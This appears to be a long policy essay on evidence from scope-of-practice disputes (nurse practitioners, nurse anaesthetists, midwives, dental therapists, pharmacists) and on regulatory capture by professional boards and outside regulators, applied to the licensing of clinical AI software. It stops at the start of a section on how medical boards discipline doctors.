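A nurse practitioner is a registered nurse with a further degree who can diagnose illnesses, order tests and prescribe. American doctors, who train for about twice as long and earn about twice as much, have warned that unsupervised nurse practitioners would misdiagnose patients and make prescribing errors, and that the sickest patients would be hurt most. Many states therefore required nurse practitioners to have an agreement with a doctor. By 2024, 30 states let them practise without a doctor's supervision (Ahn, 2025, *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes*). The dispute continues in other states, including Michigan, where the head of the state medical society said that patients "deserve to have a physician available for their care", according to the Mackinac Center's *Licensing rules make Michigan's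 health care problems worse*.

The best-known trial took place in New York. Mary Mundinger, the dean of Columbia University's nursing school, and her colleagues recruited adults who had come to an emergency department or urgent care centre and had no regular source of care. Between August 1995 and October 1997, they randomly assigned 806 patients to nurse practitioners and 510 to doctors. The nurse practitioners had the same authority as the doctors and had to see patients at the same rate.

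According to Keegan's summary in *Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners*, patients who saw nurse practitioners and patients who saw doctors were equally healthy six months later. Their test results for diabetes and asthma did not differ. Among patients with high blood pressure, the lower reading averaged 82 with nurse practitioners and 85 with doctors, a small difference in the nurses' favour. Patients rated the doctors slightly higher on one of four measures of satisfaction.

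Harold Sox, a specialist in internal medicine, wrote an editorial that appeared with the trial. Medical Economics reports that he called the evidence for equal care "far from convincing". He thought the trial too short and its patients, 90 per cent of whom were Hispanic, too unlike the general population. He also pointed out that it had not tested whether nurse practitioners could make accurate diagnoses, assess emergencies or manage complex cases. The AMA also complained of a "narrow population", according to California Healthline's *JAMA*. Only seven nurse practitioners took part, all at one clinic, and they may have been unusually good. Mundinger conceded that a longer trial with more varied patients would have been better, but maintained that nurse practitioners were a safe choice. She ran a nurse practitioners' practice in Manhattan, so she had a financial interest in the answer, as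 doctors did.

Other trials dealt with some of these objections. In *Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care*, Laurant, van der Biezen and colleagues (2018) reviewed 18 randomised trials from seven countries for Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence. They concluded that trained nurses probably achieve health outcomes at least as good as doctors do. In the eight trials that counted deaths, about 4.8 of every 1,000 patients died under nurses' care and 6.3 under doctors'. But the data are compatible with anything from 43 per cent fewer deaths to 3 per cent more, and Laurant and colleagues rate this evidence as low in certainty. Nurses spent longer with each patient, and it was unclear whether using them saved money. In many of the trials, nurses could ask a doctor for advice, so the review is weaker evidence about nurses working alone.

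Changes in state law come closer to testing nurse practitioners' independence. Traczynski and Udalova (2018), in *Nurse practitioner independence, health care utilization, and health outcomes*, used differences in when states dropped their supervision rules. After a state dropped them, people had routine check-ups more often, received better care, and made fewer emergency visits for conditions that good primary care can usually control.

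Strict rules also raised prices. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) used insurance claims to compare what insurers and families paid for a child's routine check-up. Strict rules raised the price by 3 to 16 per cent. They found no sign that the rules made care safer. The outcomes they checked included infant mortality and malpractice premiums, according to their 2014 working paper. Few of a nurse practitioner's mistakes would show up in either measure. The study also found that doctors earned less where nurse practitioners were more independent, which gave doctors a financial reason to oppose freer rules.

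When nurse practitioners worked under freer rules, employers wanted more of them and paid them more, but the number employed rose only modestly, at least at first, according to *Occupational Licensing and the Healthcare Labor Market*, a study that used data on job postings. Patients therefore gained less access to care than they might have.

Ahn's results are less favourable than those of the earlier studies. She followed patients in a national health survey as 14 states gave nurse practitioners full independence between 2010 and 2019. People with three or more chronic illnesses saw nurse practitioners more often and primary care doctors less often. Diagnoses of high blood pressure, diabetes and arthritis rose. But people rated their own health slightly lower, and the sickest patients went to the emergency department more often, though they did not spend more time in hospital. The nurse practitioners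 may have found illnesses that doctors had missed, diagnosed too freely or treated patients less well. Ahn could not fully separate these explanations, but she found little evidence that nurse practitioners kept to guidelines on antibiotics after the reforms.

### Nurse practitioners in emergency departments

The most careful study with results unfavorable to nurse practitioners is Chan and Chen's working paper *The Productivity of Professions* (2022, revised 2025). It examines 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 Veterans Health Administration emergency departments in the three years after December 2016, when the agency let nurse practitioners work without a doctor's supervision.

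At first sight, the nurse practitioners did better than the doctors. Their patients left sooner, cost less and were less likely to need a hospital stay that good care might have prevented. But the departments were giving them younger patients with fewer other illnesses. To get a fair comparison, Chan and Chen used the staff roster. Departments set their rosters months ahead, and nobody can predict who will fall ill on a particular Tuesday. Within one department, at similar times of the week and year, a patient who happened to arrive when more nurse practitioners were on duty was more likely to see one, however ill the patient was. Chan and Chen compared patients who arrived on such days with patients who arrived on others, and the advantage reversed:

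| Outcome | Nurse practitioners' patients | Doctors' patients | Effect of seeing a nurse practitioner, in the fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of stay | 120 minutes | 175 minutes | 11 per cent longer |
| Average cost of the visit | $813 | $978 | 7 per cent higher |
| Preventable hospital stay within 30 days | 0.8 per cent | 1.4 per cent | 20 per cent more |

Because preventable hospital stays are rare, the 20 per cent increase amounts to two or three more per 1,000 visits. Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. Nurse practitioners ordered more scans and asked specialists for advice more often. They also prescribed fewer opioids and more antibiotics, which Chan and Chen interpret as caution by people less sure of the diagnosis.

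Nurses' organisations objected to the study. *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED* quotes Jennifer Schmitz, then president of the Emergency Nurses Association, who had "concerns about the study's methodology" and thought it belittled nurse practitioners' work. But the method is the study's main strength. Chan and Chen checked that patients were alike on days with more and fewer nurse practitioners on duty, and got similar results from a larger sample of 110 departments. The study appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2026, according to the AMA's *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*.

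The AMA headed another article *Nurse practitioners' care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*. The study it reported, by Chan and Chen, also has a result less favourable to the AMA. They estimated that performance varied more within each profession than between the two, and that a randomly chosen nurse practitioner would outperform a randomly chosen doctor 38 per cent of the time. Yet departments set pay and assigned cases mainly by profession, and hardly at all by individual performance.

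The emergency department results probably differ from those of the trials in ordinary clinics mainly because emergency work is harder. The gap in cost and length of stay was smaller for patients who were less severely ill and had fewer other conditions. Chan and Chen estimated that having nurse practitioners see a quarter of emergency patients, with an average mix of cases, would cost the veterans' system $129 million a year after allowing for their lower pay. If they saw the simplest quarter instead, the cost would be about a fifth of that.

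Training seems to matter too, since the gap in some outcomes narrowed among people who had already treated many patients. The clinic trials may have been too small to detect a difference of this size. At the extra rate Chan and Chen found, the nurse practitioners' 806 patients in Mundinger's trial would have had about two more preventable hospital stays.

The veterans' departments had to keep at least one doctor on duty at all times, but nurse practitioners' patients fared no better when the doctors on duty were more skilled. Having a doctor nearby therefore explains less of the nurse practitioners' results than one might expect. Chan and Chen report that in *Doing More with Less* (Currie and Zhang, 2025), nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the veterans' primary care clinics may have done no worse than doctors. But most of that study's data come from before December 2016, when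 a doctor still had to supervise them.

In February 2026, Cochrane published *What are the effects of hospital care delivered by a nurse…*, a review of 82 studies, with 28,041 patients, in which nurses replaced doctors in hospitals. It found that the change probably made little or no difference to deaths and may have made little or no difference to accidents and other safety problems. The average study had about 340 patients, and some of the nurses worked under a doctor's supervision. The Royal College of Physicians (2026), which represents hospital doctors in Britain, responded that doctors' long training equips them to treat patients with several conditions when the information is incomplete. Chan and Chen's results support that claim for the hardest cases, but it does not follow that a doctor should handle the simple ones.

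### Anaesthesia without a doctor in charge

A patient who stops breathing under anaesthesia can die within minutes. Anaesthesiologists, the doctors who specialise in anaesthesia, warned that more patients would die if nurse anaesthetists worked without a doctor's supervision. In 2001, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, allowed states to opt out of its supervision rule, and 14 had done so by 2005. Dulisse and Cromwell (2010), in *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision by Physicians*, analysed Medicare records from 1999 to 2005 and found no evidence that opting out had led to more deaths or complications.

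The nurse anaesthetists' association paid for Dulisse and Cromwell's study, and anaesthesiologists objected that billing records do not reliably show whether a doctor was helping. The objection has some merit. Tradeoffs (2023), a health-policy news organisation, explains that insurers have for decades let nurse practitioners and physician assistants bill under a supervising doctor's name, which hides who gave the care. A hospital could also keep its doctors in charge after the state stopped requiring it. The study is therefore better evidence about the effects of changing the law than about the effects of removing the doctor.

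The anaesthesiologists had their own study, *Anesthesiologist Direction and Patient Outcomes* (Silber and colleagues, 2000), which looked at about 217,000 older surgical patients in Pennsylvania in the early 1990s. It found 2.5 more deaths per 1,000 patients when no anaesthesiologist had directed the care. But Medicare still required a doctor to supervise the nurse, so when no anaesthesiologist did, another doctor, such as the surgeon, was supposed to. The study therefore compared anaesthesiologists with other doctors and could not show what happens when a nurse works alone. A 2014 Cochrane review found no randomised trials on the question and reached no firm conclusion. This is the only one of these disputes in which neither side's prediction has been properly tested.

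### Midwives and the first licences

Early midwife licensing is strong evidence for letting professions decide who does their tasks. Around 1900, midwives attended about half of American births. Many had no formal training, and most states did not require a licence. Doctors and health officials blamed midwives for childbed fever, an infection that caused about half of all maternal deaths. Some doctors wanted to abolish midwifery, while others would accept it with licences, closer supervision and lessons in antiseptic technique.

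*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) used data from 1900 to 1940 to compare maternal deaths across states as 22 of them introduced compulsory licences for midwives. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent, or roughly 47 deaths per 100,000 births from an average of about 648. Midwives attended only some births. If they attended 40 per cent and only their patients benefited, the death rate among those patients fell by about 18 per cent.

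Anderson and colleagues found no sign that deaths from tetanus or from sepsis unrelated to childbirth fell after the midwife laws. Those deaths should also have fallen if a general improvement in hygiene had produced the pattern.

The doctors, however, misjudged who was more dangerous. Studies from the period found that mothers were more likely to die with a doctor than with a trained midwife. Doctors carried infections from their other patients and often used forceps unnecessarily. They also had a financial interest in driving midwives out, but some of them proposed a rule that saved lives.

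The results of the midwife laws and the nurse practitioner trials are compatible because they concern different kinds of rule. The midwife laws introduced a minimum standard where there had been none. Nurse practitioners already had a licence and years of training, and the dispute was over whether they also needed a doctor. The same dispute has arisen in modern midwifery. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Markowitz and others, which found no evidence that putting certified nurse-midwives under a doctor's supervision improved babies' birth weight or prevented injuries, but found that it made Caesarean sections more likely.

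### Dentists and pharmacists

Dentists have also opposed giving their tasks to other workers. Dental therapists have less training than dentists but can fill and pull teeth. When they began work in remote Alaska Native villages in the 2000s, the American Dental Association warned that it was unsafe for anyone but a dentist to carry out irreversible procedures. It went to court in 2006 to stop them, without success. *Dental Therapists Linked to Improved Dental Outcomes for Alaska Native Communities in the Yukon-Kuskokwim Delta* (Chi and colleagues, 2018) compared villages over the following decade. Where therapists had worked more days, people had more preventive care and fewer teeth pulled. The study was not a randomised trial, and it mostly compared therapists with very little dental care of any kind, but that was the realistic alternative for those villages.

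A 2013 review by Wright and colleagues in the American Dental Association's own journal covered dental therapists in several countries and rated the evidence as poor. Where therapists did some of the work, the review found about as much new decay as elsewhere, but less untreated decay.

Dental hygienists, who mainly clean teeth and prevent disease, have sought the right to work without a dentist. Langelier and colleagues (2016), in *Expanded Scopes of Practice for Dental Hygienists Associated with Improved Oral Health Outcomes for Adults*, found that adults had lost fewer teeth to decay and disease in states that gave hygienists more independence. Those states may also differ in other ways that affect people's teeth, so this is weaker evidence than a trial. Stricter licensing of dentists does not seem to have helped patients much. Anderson and colleagues describe a study in which Kleiner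 and Kudrle (2000) compared the teeth of Air Force recruits from different states. Recruits from the strictest states did not have healthier teeth than the others, though basic dental work appeared to cost more there.

Pharmacists took over vaccination with less trouble. By 2009 every American state let them give flu vaccines. Steyer and colleagues (2004) had found higher vaccination rates among older people in states that already allowed it. Vaccination is a simple task for a pharmacist because the patient is usually healthy and the dose is standard.

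Prescribing is harder, and doctors object to it more. In 2024, eight states rejected bills to let pharmacists test patients for an illness and prescribe a treatment, according to Henry. Pharmacists in Alberta, Canada, can already qualify to prescribe. In *Randomized Trial of the Effect of Pharmacist Prescribing on Improving Blood Pressure in the Community*, Tsuyuki and colleagues (2015) assigned 248 patients with poorly controlled blood pressure to either a prescribing pharmacist or usual care. After six months, the upper reading had fallen by 18.3 points with the pharmacists and 11.8 points with usual care.

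This trial is the closest to Utah's prescription pilot, but its pharmacists measured patients' blood pressure, changed drugs or doses, and followed up. It therefore gives little reason to expect the same improvement from software that can only renew existing prescriptions.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

This history is most useful for judging predictions. Doctors predicted that nurse practitioners would cause harm in ordinary clinics, and randomised trials did not find it. Legislators should therefore ask for evidence when the AMA warns about AI, as they should have done with nurses. They should be just as demanding of the newcomers, who also have something to gain. Mundinger had her own practice, the nurse anaesthetists paid for the study that cleared them, and Doctronic's chief executives co-wrote the study that supported its application to Utah. The midwife laws show that a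 profession with something to gain may still be right about a particular danger.

The history also supports dividing work by difficulty. Nurse practitioners did about as well as doctors with routine illness and somewhat worse with emergencies, which suggests that a single rule for all of medicine would be too strict for some tasks or too lax for others. Utah is trying to divide work this way with its list of permitted drugs. Ahn's study shows how such a division can fail, because sicker patients moved towards nurse practitioners once the nurses could practise independently. Software that proves safe for people with one stable condition may soon attract people with several conditions, especially if they can't find a doctor.

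The comparison is weaker in how far trial results generalize. Nurse practitioners have similar degrees and must meet common standards, so a trial of a few of them is evidence about the rest. AI systems have no such common training, so a good result for one company's software is hardly evidence about another's. Chan and Chen found that even among doctors and nurses, profession was a poor guide to how good an individual was. States have even less reason to judge software by category, since they can test each program directly.

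A software error can also affect every patient at once. Suppose 1,000 prescribers each have 10 patients with failing kidneys, and one prescriber in every 100 does not know that a certain drug is dangerous for such patients. Those 10 prescribers endanger 100 patients. Now suppose a single program treats all 10,000 patients and has a one-in-100 chance of the same gap in its knowledge. The average harm is the same, but the program will probably endanger nobody and might endanger all 10,000. Opening a task to nurse practitioners did not carry this risk, because a bad one could harm only their own patients. On the other hand, a single well-chosen test case would reveal the program's gap and one correction would protect every patient, whereas the 10 prescribers would have to be found one at a time.

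Because AI systems are updated, evidence about them also needs renewing in a way that evidence about nurse practitioners did not. Mundinger's team began recruiting in August 1995 and published in January 2000, and nurse practitioners had not changed much in the meantime. A trial that slow would be of little use for software, because its makers may have replaced the tested version several times by then. Experience generally made nurse practitioners better, but an update can make a program worse at a task it used to do well.

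Nurse practitioners also had their own licences. When a state freed them from a doctor's supervision, a nursing board could still investigate them and stop them from practising. When software works without a doctor, as in the last phase of Utah's pilot, there may be no licensed person for a board to discipline. A state can withdraw the company's permission, but that stops the service for every patient, including those it was treating well, so officials may hesitate to do it over a single serious mistake.

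Software could do more than nurses did for people who cannot get care. The reforms brought in few extra nurse practitioners because each one takes years to train. A program that works for 1,000 patients can soon work for a million, so an unnecessary restriction on it would harm patients far more than the old restrictions on nurses did.

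## Protectionism in professional boards and capture of outside regulators

An unnecessary restriction on software could last for years if the people who benefit from it fight harder than the people it harms. In 1971 the economist George Stigler explained why the beneficiaries usually fight harder. His explanation applies equally to doctors who want to keep AI out of medicine and to AI companies seeking a regulator that favors them.

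### Why small groups win

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries generally seek out regulation, and that governments design and run it mainly for the industries' benefit. An industry could ask the state for money instead, but a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, while a rule restricting entry keeps them out. Stigler therefore expected every occupation with enough political power to try to control entry. Licensing does this well because working without a licence is a crime.

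Voters put up with protectionist rules because each one costs them too little to be worth fighting. Suppose a rule that requires a doctor's visit for every renewal costs a million patients 5 dollars a year each. Of that 5 million, 4 million goes to 1,000 doctors, or 4,000 dollars each, and the rest is wasted. A patient who spent an hour reading the bill would lose more than 5 dollars' worth of time. A doctor would happily give 200 dollars to defend the rule, and 1,000 doctors would raise 200,000. A legislator who voted against it would gain 1,000 determined opponents and few supporters, since most patients would never hear of the vote. Patients also can't vote on the rule itself, only for a representative who will decide hundreds of questions, most of which matter more to them.

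Stigler's evidence for his theory was thin. His best example was trucking, which railways wanted to hold back. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with trains. He also tried to use an occupation's size and its concentration in large cities to predict when each state would first license it. More than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he called the results "not robust". A critique on ProMarket, a website about competition policy, calls his statistics crude and objects that two short case studies can't support a theory of all regulation.

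The economist Sam Peltzman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), thinks the theory fits trucking and occupational licences but does not easily explain the health, safety and environmental rules that spread from the 1970s. Many of those rules cost industries a great deal. A licence for clinical AI would belong to both groups, because it would control who may enter the market and how safe the product must be.

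Stigler thought outside regulators were no safer than professional ones. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, had not let any new airline into the main American routes since its creation in 1938. He also noticed that organised customers can resist. States with a lot of livestock, where farmers had reason to oppose licensing for veterinarians, introduced it later. In the dispute over AI, the organised opponents of doctors are the AI companies. Neither side represents patients, though patients may benefit when one side happens to want what they need.

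### Teeth whitening in North Carolina

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and by 2003 nondentists were offering it for less. Dentists complained to the state's dental board. The U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) records that few of the complaints warned of harm to customers and most were about the low prices.

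By law, six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. Eight of the ten people who served on it during the dispute had earned substantial fees from teeth whitening. A dentist led the board's inquiry, without the hygienist or the consumer member taking part. From 2006 the board sent whiteners and their suppliers at least 47 letters ordering them to stop, often with a warning that practising dentistry without a licence is a crime. It also suggested that shopping malls consider expelling whitening kiosks, and the whiteners stopped offering the service.

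North Carolina's dental law did not mention teeth whitening, which did not exist when the legislature passed the law. The board could have proposed a formal rule, but a commission appointed by the legislature would then have reviewed it. The board avoided that review by sending letters instead.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, brought a case against the board in 2010. It rejected the board's safety argument, citing "a wealth of evidence" that teeth whitening by non-dentists was safe. The board argued that it was exempt as a state agency, because competition law generally does not apply to states. The Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. The Court held that a board controlled by people who practise the occupation shares the state's immunity only if the state actively supervises it, and that an unused power to supervise is not enough.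 The supervisor must examine the decision itself and not just the procedure, must be able to veto or change it, and must not work in the same market.

Justice Alito, dissenting, thought the board was plainly a state agency and that this should have decided the case. He did not deny that professions often use licensing for their own benefit, but he warned that judges would struggle to decide which agencies are structured to resist capture.

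The case matters for AI because many licensing laws are older than the technology, so someone has to decide whether they cover it. If a board decides alone, the people interpreting the law may be the ones who would lose business to AI.

### How many boards look like North Carolina's

By Allensworth's count, the law gives licence holders a majority on 85 per cent of licensing boards. Some of these boards license several occupations, such as dentists and hygienists, whose interests may differ. Members of a single occupation have a majority on 1,239 boards, or 69 per cent of the total.

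She also read the minutes of more than 80 boards and found that practitioners had more control than the statutes suggested. New Jersey's court reporting board should have six members, with practitioners in the minority, but at several meetings the only two people present were court reporters, and they made the decisions. The lay member of South Carolina's dental board cannot vote on licensing examinations. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Choosing the Gatekeepers* adds that some boards have so few public seats that they can hold a valid meeting with no public member present. The foundation campaigns against licensing rules, but its account agrees with Allensworth's on this point.

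A majority gives practitioners the opportunity to protect their incomes, but Allensworth's count does not show how often they take it. Within about two years of the Supreme Court's ruling, companies and individuals who suspected such protectionism had filed more than a dozen suits against boards in ten states, over matters from hearing aids to animal medicines. The ruling had adopted much of the reasoning in *Cartels by Another Name*, an article it cited and that Allensworth had written with Edlin under her earlier name, Haw.

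### The AMA's boycott of chiropractors

In 1963 the American Medical Association (AMA) set up a Committee on Quackery, which worked to eliminate chiropractic. The AMA's code of ethics already barred doctors from associating professionally with "unscientific practitioners", and in 1966 its delegates declared chiropractic an unscientific cult. After that, doctors breached the code if they referred patients to chiropractors, accepted patients from them, taught them or ran tests for them.

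Four chiropractors sued the American Medical Association (AMA) in 1976. A jury sided with the AMA, but an appeal court ordered a new trial, and in 1987 the trial judge found that the AMA had organised an illegal boycott. Judge Manion upheld that decision in *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1990), quoting the goal set out in an internal memorandum: "the containment of chiropractic and, ultimately, the elimination of chiropractic".

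The courts had allowed the AMA a defence based on patient care. The AMA had to show that it acted out of a genuine concern for scientific treatment, that this concern was objectively reasonable, and that it could not have met the concern in a way that restricted competition less. It failed on the last two points. It had not shown that its concern was reasonable throughout 1966 to 1980, and it could have protected patients without a nationwide campaign against a licensed profession. The judgment does not establish that chiropractic works, but by 1979 the AMA itself had accepted that some of what chiropractors did had therapeutic value.

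The AMA dropped the ethical rule in 1980, after the chiropractors had suffered for more than a decade. They had given up their claim for damages before the second trial, so the court instead ordered the AMA to publicise that doctors were free to work with them.

### Telephone doctors in Texas

Teladoc's doctors treat patients by telephone. In 2011 the Texas Medical Board told the company that its doctors could not prescribe most drugs without first examining the patient face to face. A Texas appeal court found that the board had in effect rewritten its rule without following the proper procedure. The board issued an emergency rule in January 2015, and a judge blocked that rule too. In April the board formally adopted the requirement, and Teladoc sued in federal court under competition law.

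In *Teladoc, Inc. v. Texas Medical Board* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas suspended the rule until trial. Teladoc presented evidence that a consultation cost $40, compared with $145 for a visit to a doctor and $1,957 for a visit to an emergency room. This comparison overstates the savings, because employers also paid Teladoc a subscription and many emergency room patients are much sicker. But about half of Teladoc's patients had no regular doctor, and one Teladoc doctor testified that some of his patients would otherwise have gone without treatment. The board responded with doctors' accounts of mistaken telephone diagnoses. The court considered this evidence essentially anecdotal and noted research suggesting that doctors often prescribe antibiotics wrongly even after examining the patient in person.

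The board had not claimed immunity at that stage, so the court did not decide in that order whether Texas supervised it closely enough. When the court later refused to dismiss the case, the board appealed, and the Justice Department and the FTC both filed briefs. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, Texas then dropped the appeal. Morgan Lewis' *Telehealth Expansion Finally Comes to Texas* (2017) reports that the board, after its defeats in court, agreed to support a law allowing telephone and online care. The governor signed it on 27 May 2017, and Healthcare IT News' *Teladoc drops Texas lawsuit as state adopts new telemedicine regulation* reports that the lawsuit ended on 30 November. No court gave a final ruling on whether the board had broken the law.

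An AI company would find this case harder to win. Every Teladoc doctor held a Texas licence, and the judge doubted that the new rule would improve care partly because the board could already discipline any doctor who gave poor treatment. If software prescribed alone, the board would have no doctor to discipline.

### Telling protection from protectionism

Licensing raises practitioners' pay. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that licensed workers earned about 18 per cent more than similar unlicensed workers. Kleiner had earlier used a wage gap of this kind to estimate that licensing costs American consumers between 116 and 139 billion dollars a year, a figure that Allensworth cites. This figure measures money that moves from customers to practitioners. The wage gap can't show whether licensing also improves the work, which would give customers something in return.

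Defenders of licensing can therefore reply that a rule may both raise incomes and protect clients. In the example based on Leland's model, a minimum standard raised the price of advice from $30 to $80, but the average value of the advice rose by the same amount. Midwife licensing saved mothers' lives even though doctors stood to gain from it.

The best evidence on whether a rule protects clients or incomes comes from comparing places with and without it. If prices are lower without the rule and clients do no worse, the rule was mainly protecting incomes. Such comparisons have weighed against requiring doctors to supervise nurse practitioners in routine care, and have supported midwife licensing. Nobody can make this comparison for AI until some state lets it do the restricted tasks and measures the results, which is a good reason to allow carefully monitored pilots.

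Until then, the three cases suggest other warning signs. In North Carolina, the complaints were about prices. In Texas, Teladoc pointed out that the board demanded a prior examination from telephone doctors but accepted "on call" cover, in which one doctor stands in for another. A profession that really fears a danger should also guard against it in its own members' work. The AMA's boycott failed because a narrower measure would have protected patients.

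By these tests, the complaints about Utah's pilot are mixed. The objection to flecainide concerned a specific drug and danger, and the state could meet it by removing that drug from the list. The Utah board's demand that a clinician reassess the patient at every refill would shut out the software altogether. It would also set a higher standard than many doctors meet, if the state is right that they often approve refills for colleagues with little review.

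### Boeing and the aviation regulator

Outside regulators have a different weakness. They depend on the companies they regulate for information, for technical staff and sometimes for money.

The Federal Aviation Administration certifies American aircraft. It has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the company selected and managed these employees as well as paying them. The House transportation committee's 2020 final report on the aircraft describes an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 per cent of respondents had perceived possible undue pressure.

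Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need, though a jury later acquitted one of the two of fraud. Manuals for airline pilots did not mention the software. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

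The deception explains part of the failure, and even a regulator with no ties to industry can be deceived. But it does not explain why the FAA let the plane keep flying after the first crash while Boeing worked on a fix. The agency's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the software might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on other safety questions after Boeing objected. In December 2020, Congress responded with a law that requires the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and punishes managers who interfere with them.

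Utah's first AI pilot has a similar arrangement, since the doctors who review the software's renewals work for Doctronic. The state has no evidence that anyone has pressured them to approve more renewals. But the decision on whether the software may work alone will depend on figures from people whose employer wants it to. The outside auditors in Nolla's contract are a clear improvement.

### When companies pay the regulator

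Fees from industry provide nearly half of the FDA's budget. Congress introduced the fees for drug makers in 1992, when companies and patients were complaining about slow approvals. Companies pay for each application, and the FDA commits to deciding most of them by a deadline. The arrangement expires every five years, and the agency negotiates new terms with the industry before Congress votes. Drug makers therefore can't refuse to pay over one unwelcome decision, but they have a say in the agency's goals.

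Evidence on the effect of the deadlines is divided. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their analysis. In the same year, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approval had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. If both studies are right, the deadlines led to some careless approvals but were still worth having. The industry paid for speed, which many patients also wanted.

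Professional boards have the same problem, since many are funded by fees from the people they license. Companies would have far more influence if they could choose their regulator, as they could in Hadfield and Clark's market of private regulators.

### What each side asked for in 2026

GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that in 2026 developers of AI agents for health care were lobbying federal officials for a national licence. They argue that one approval should let a tool operate everywhere, because going from state to state slows innovation. This argument is fair, since a program that is safe in Ohio is also safe in Indiana. But a national licence would also have two effects that Stigler would have expected an industry to want. It would take the decision away from the fifty states' medical boards, and if it were expensive to obtain,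 it would protect the first companies to get one from later rivals.

The Cicero Institute has done much of the work in the states through its model bill. Its founder, Joe Lonsdale, also runs 8VC, a venture capital firm that invests in health technology. Larger sums are going into AI politics generally. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, chiefly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Legislators deciding on clinical AI will know about this money, though it is not specifically for clinical licensing.

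The AMA has long been among the biggest spenders on federal lobbying, at around $20 million a year in recent years. That total covers every issue it lobbies on, above all Medicare payments to doctors. Federal disclosure forms list the subjects of lobbying but not the amount spent on each, so outsiders cannot tell how much goes to AI.

In August 2026 the American Medical Association described a letter that its chief executive, John Whyte, had sent to Washington state's medical commission about two proposals. Whyte supported a statement that AI cannot hold a medical licence. He also praised a draft policy under which AI may inform care but may not diagnose, treat or prescribe by itself, and doctors keep the final say. But he objected to a clause that made doctors fully responsible for any harm from an AI tool, even if the tool malfunctioned or their employer had made them use it. He warned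 that doctors would respond by using AI as little as possible.

The AMA wants doctors to keep the authority and give up some of the liability, which invites scepticism. The AI companies' allies are asking for something similar in the Cicero bill, which would let companies treat patients on their own and would cap part of the damages. The two requests differ considerably for an injured patient. The AMA would move liability to whoever could best have prevented the harm, often the developer, so someone would still owe the patient full compensation. Under the cap, the patient would bear part of the loss. Whyte's argument is strong for a doctor whose hospital requires the tool, but weaker for one who chose the tool and had the final say over its answer.

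Competition law can't settle this contest. Judge Manion explained in the chiropractors' case that businesses and associations may jointly ask legislatures for laws, even ones that would reduce competition. The AMA broke the law by organising a boycott, but it is free to lobby for a ban on autonomous AI, as AI companies are to lobby for a law that removes medical boards from the decision.

### Safeguards against both

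One traditional protection against capture is to make regulators hard to dismiss. The American Prospect's *Supreme Court Assault on Congress Anti Monopoly Solution* (2026) argues that commissioners who can't lose their posts over a decision will judge companies by what they did, not by whom they support. Federal regulators lost much of this protection in June, when the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) against the limits on dismissing FTC commissioners that it had upheld in 1935. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion*, the majority believed that the president must be able to remove any officer who exercises executive power. A company with influence in the White House could now hope to stop an FTC case by having the commissioners replaced.

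No public official could remove the elected dentists from North Carolina's dental board, which made it easier for them to act in their colleagues' interests. Whether regulators should be hard to dismiss therefore depends on who chose them and what they stand to gain.

Giving several bodies the power to act has a better record. The FTC stopped the dental board when North Carolina had not, and federal agencies joined the case against the Texas board. The American Prospect also argues for spreading enforcement among agencies, so that an industry that captures one still has to deal with the others. The second body only needs the power to step in when the first goes wrong. Requiring two approvals for every product can keep out good software.

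The Supreme Court's conditions for supervising a board would also suit the supervision of an outside regulator. When an AI office waives a rule for a company, someone with no stake in that company could examine the reasons and the data, with the power to change or cancel the waiver. The FAA had the power to check the work it left to Boeing, but did too little checking. Proper checks require data that the company did not select and staff who understand the technology, and both cost public money.

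Stigler advised rewarding regulators for something other than their services to the industry. For AI, the simplest first step would be to bar people from voting on decisions that affect their own income. A doctor who earns fees from prescription renewals could tell a regulator which drugs are dangerous, and an engineer with shares in an AI company could explain how the software fails, but neither could vote on whether the software may prescribe. North Carolina's dental board would have broken this rule, and the board in the Cicero bill could too, because the bill doesn't ban members who work for AI companies.

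## Whether professions police their own members firmly enough

North Carolina's dental board moved against people who whitened teeth without a licence. Critics of professional boards also complain that they are slow to act against their own licensed members. If the critics are right, letting professions decide which tasks to delegate to AI risks not only protectionism but also allowing careless doctors and lawyers to use AI badly and go on practising.

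### How often medical boards punish doctors

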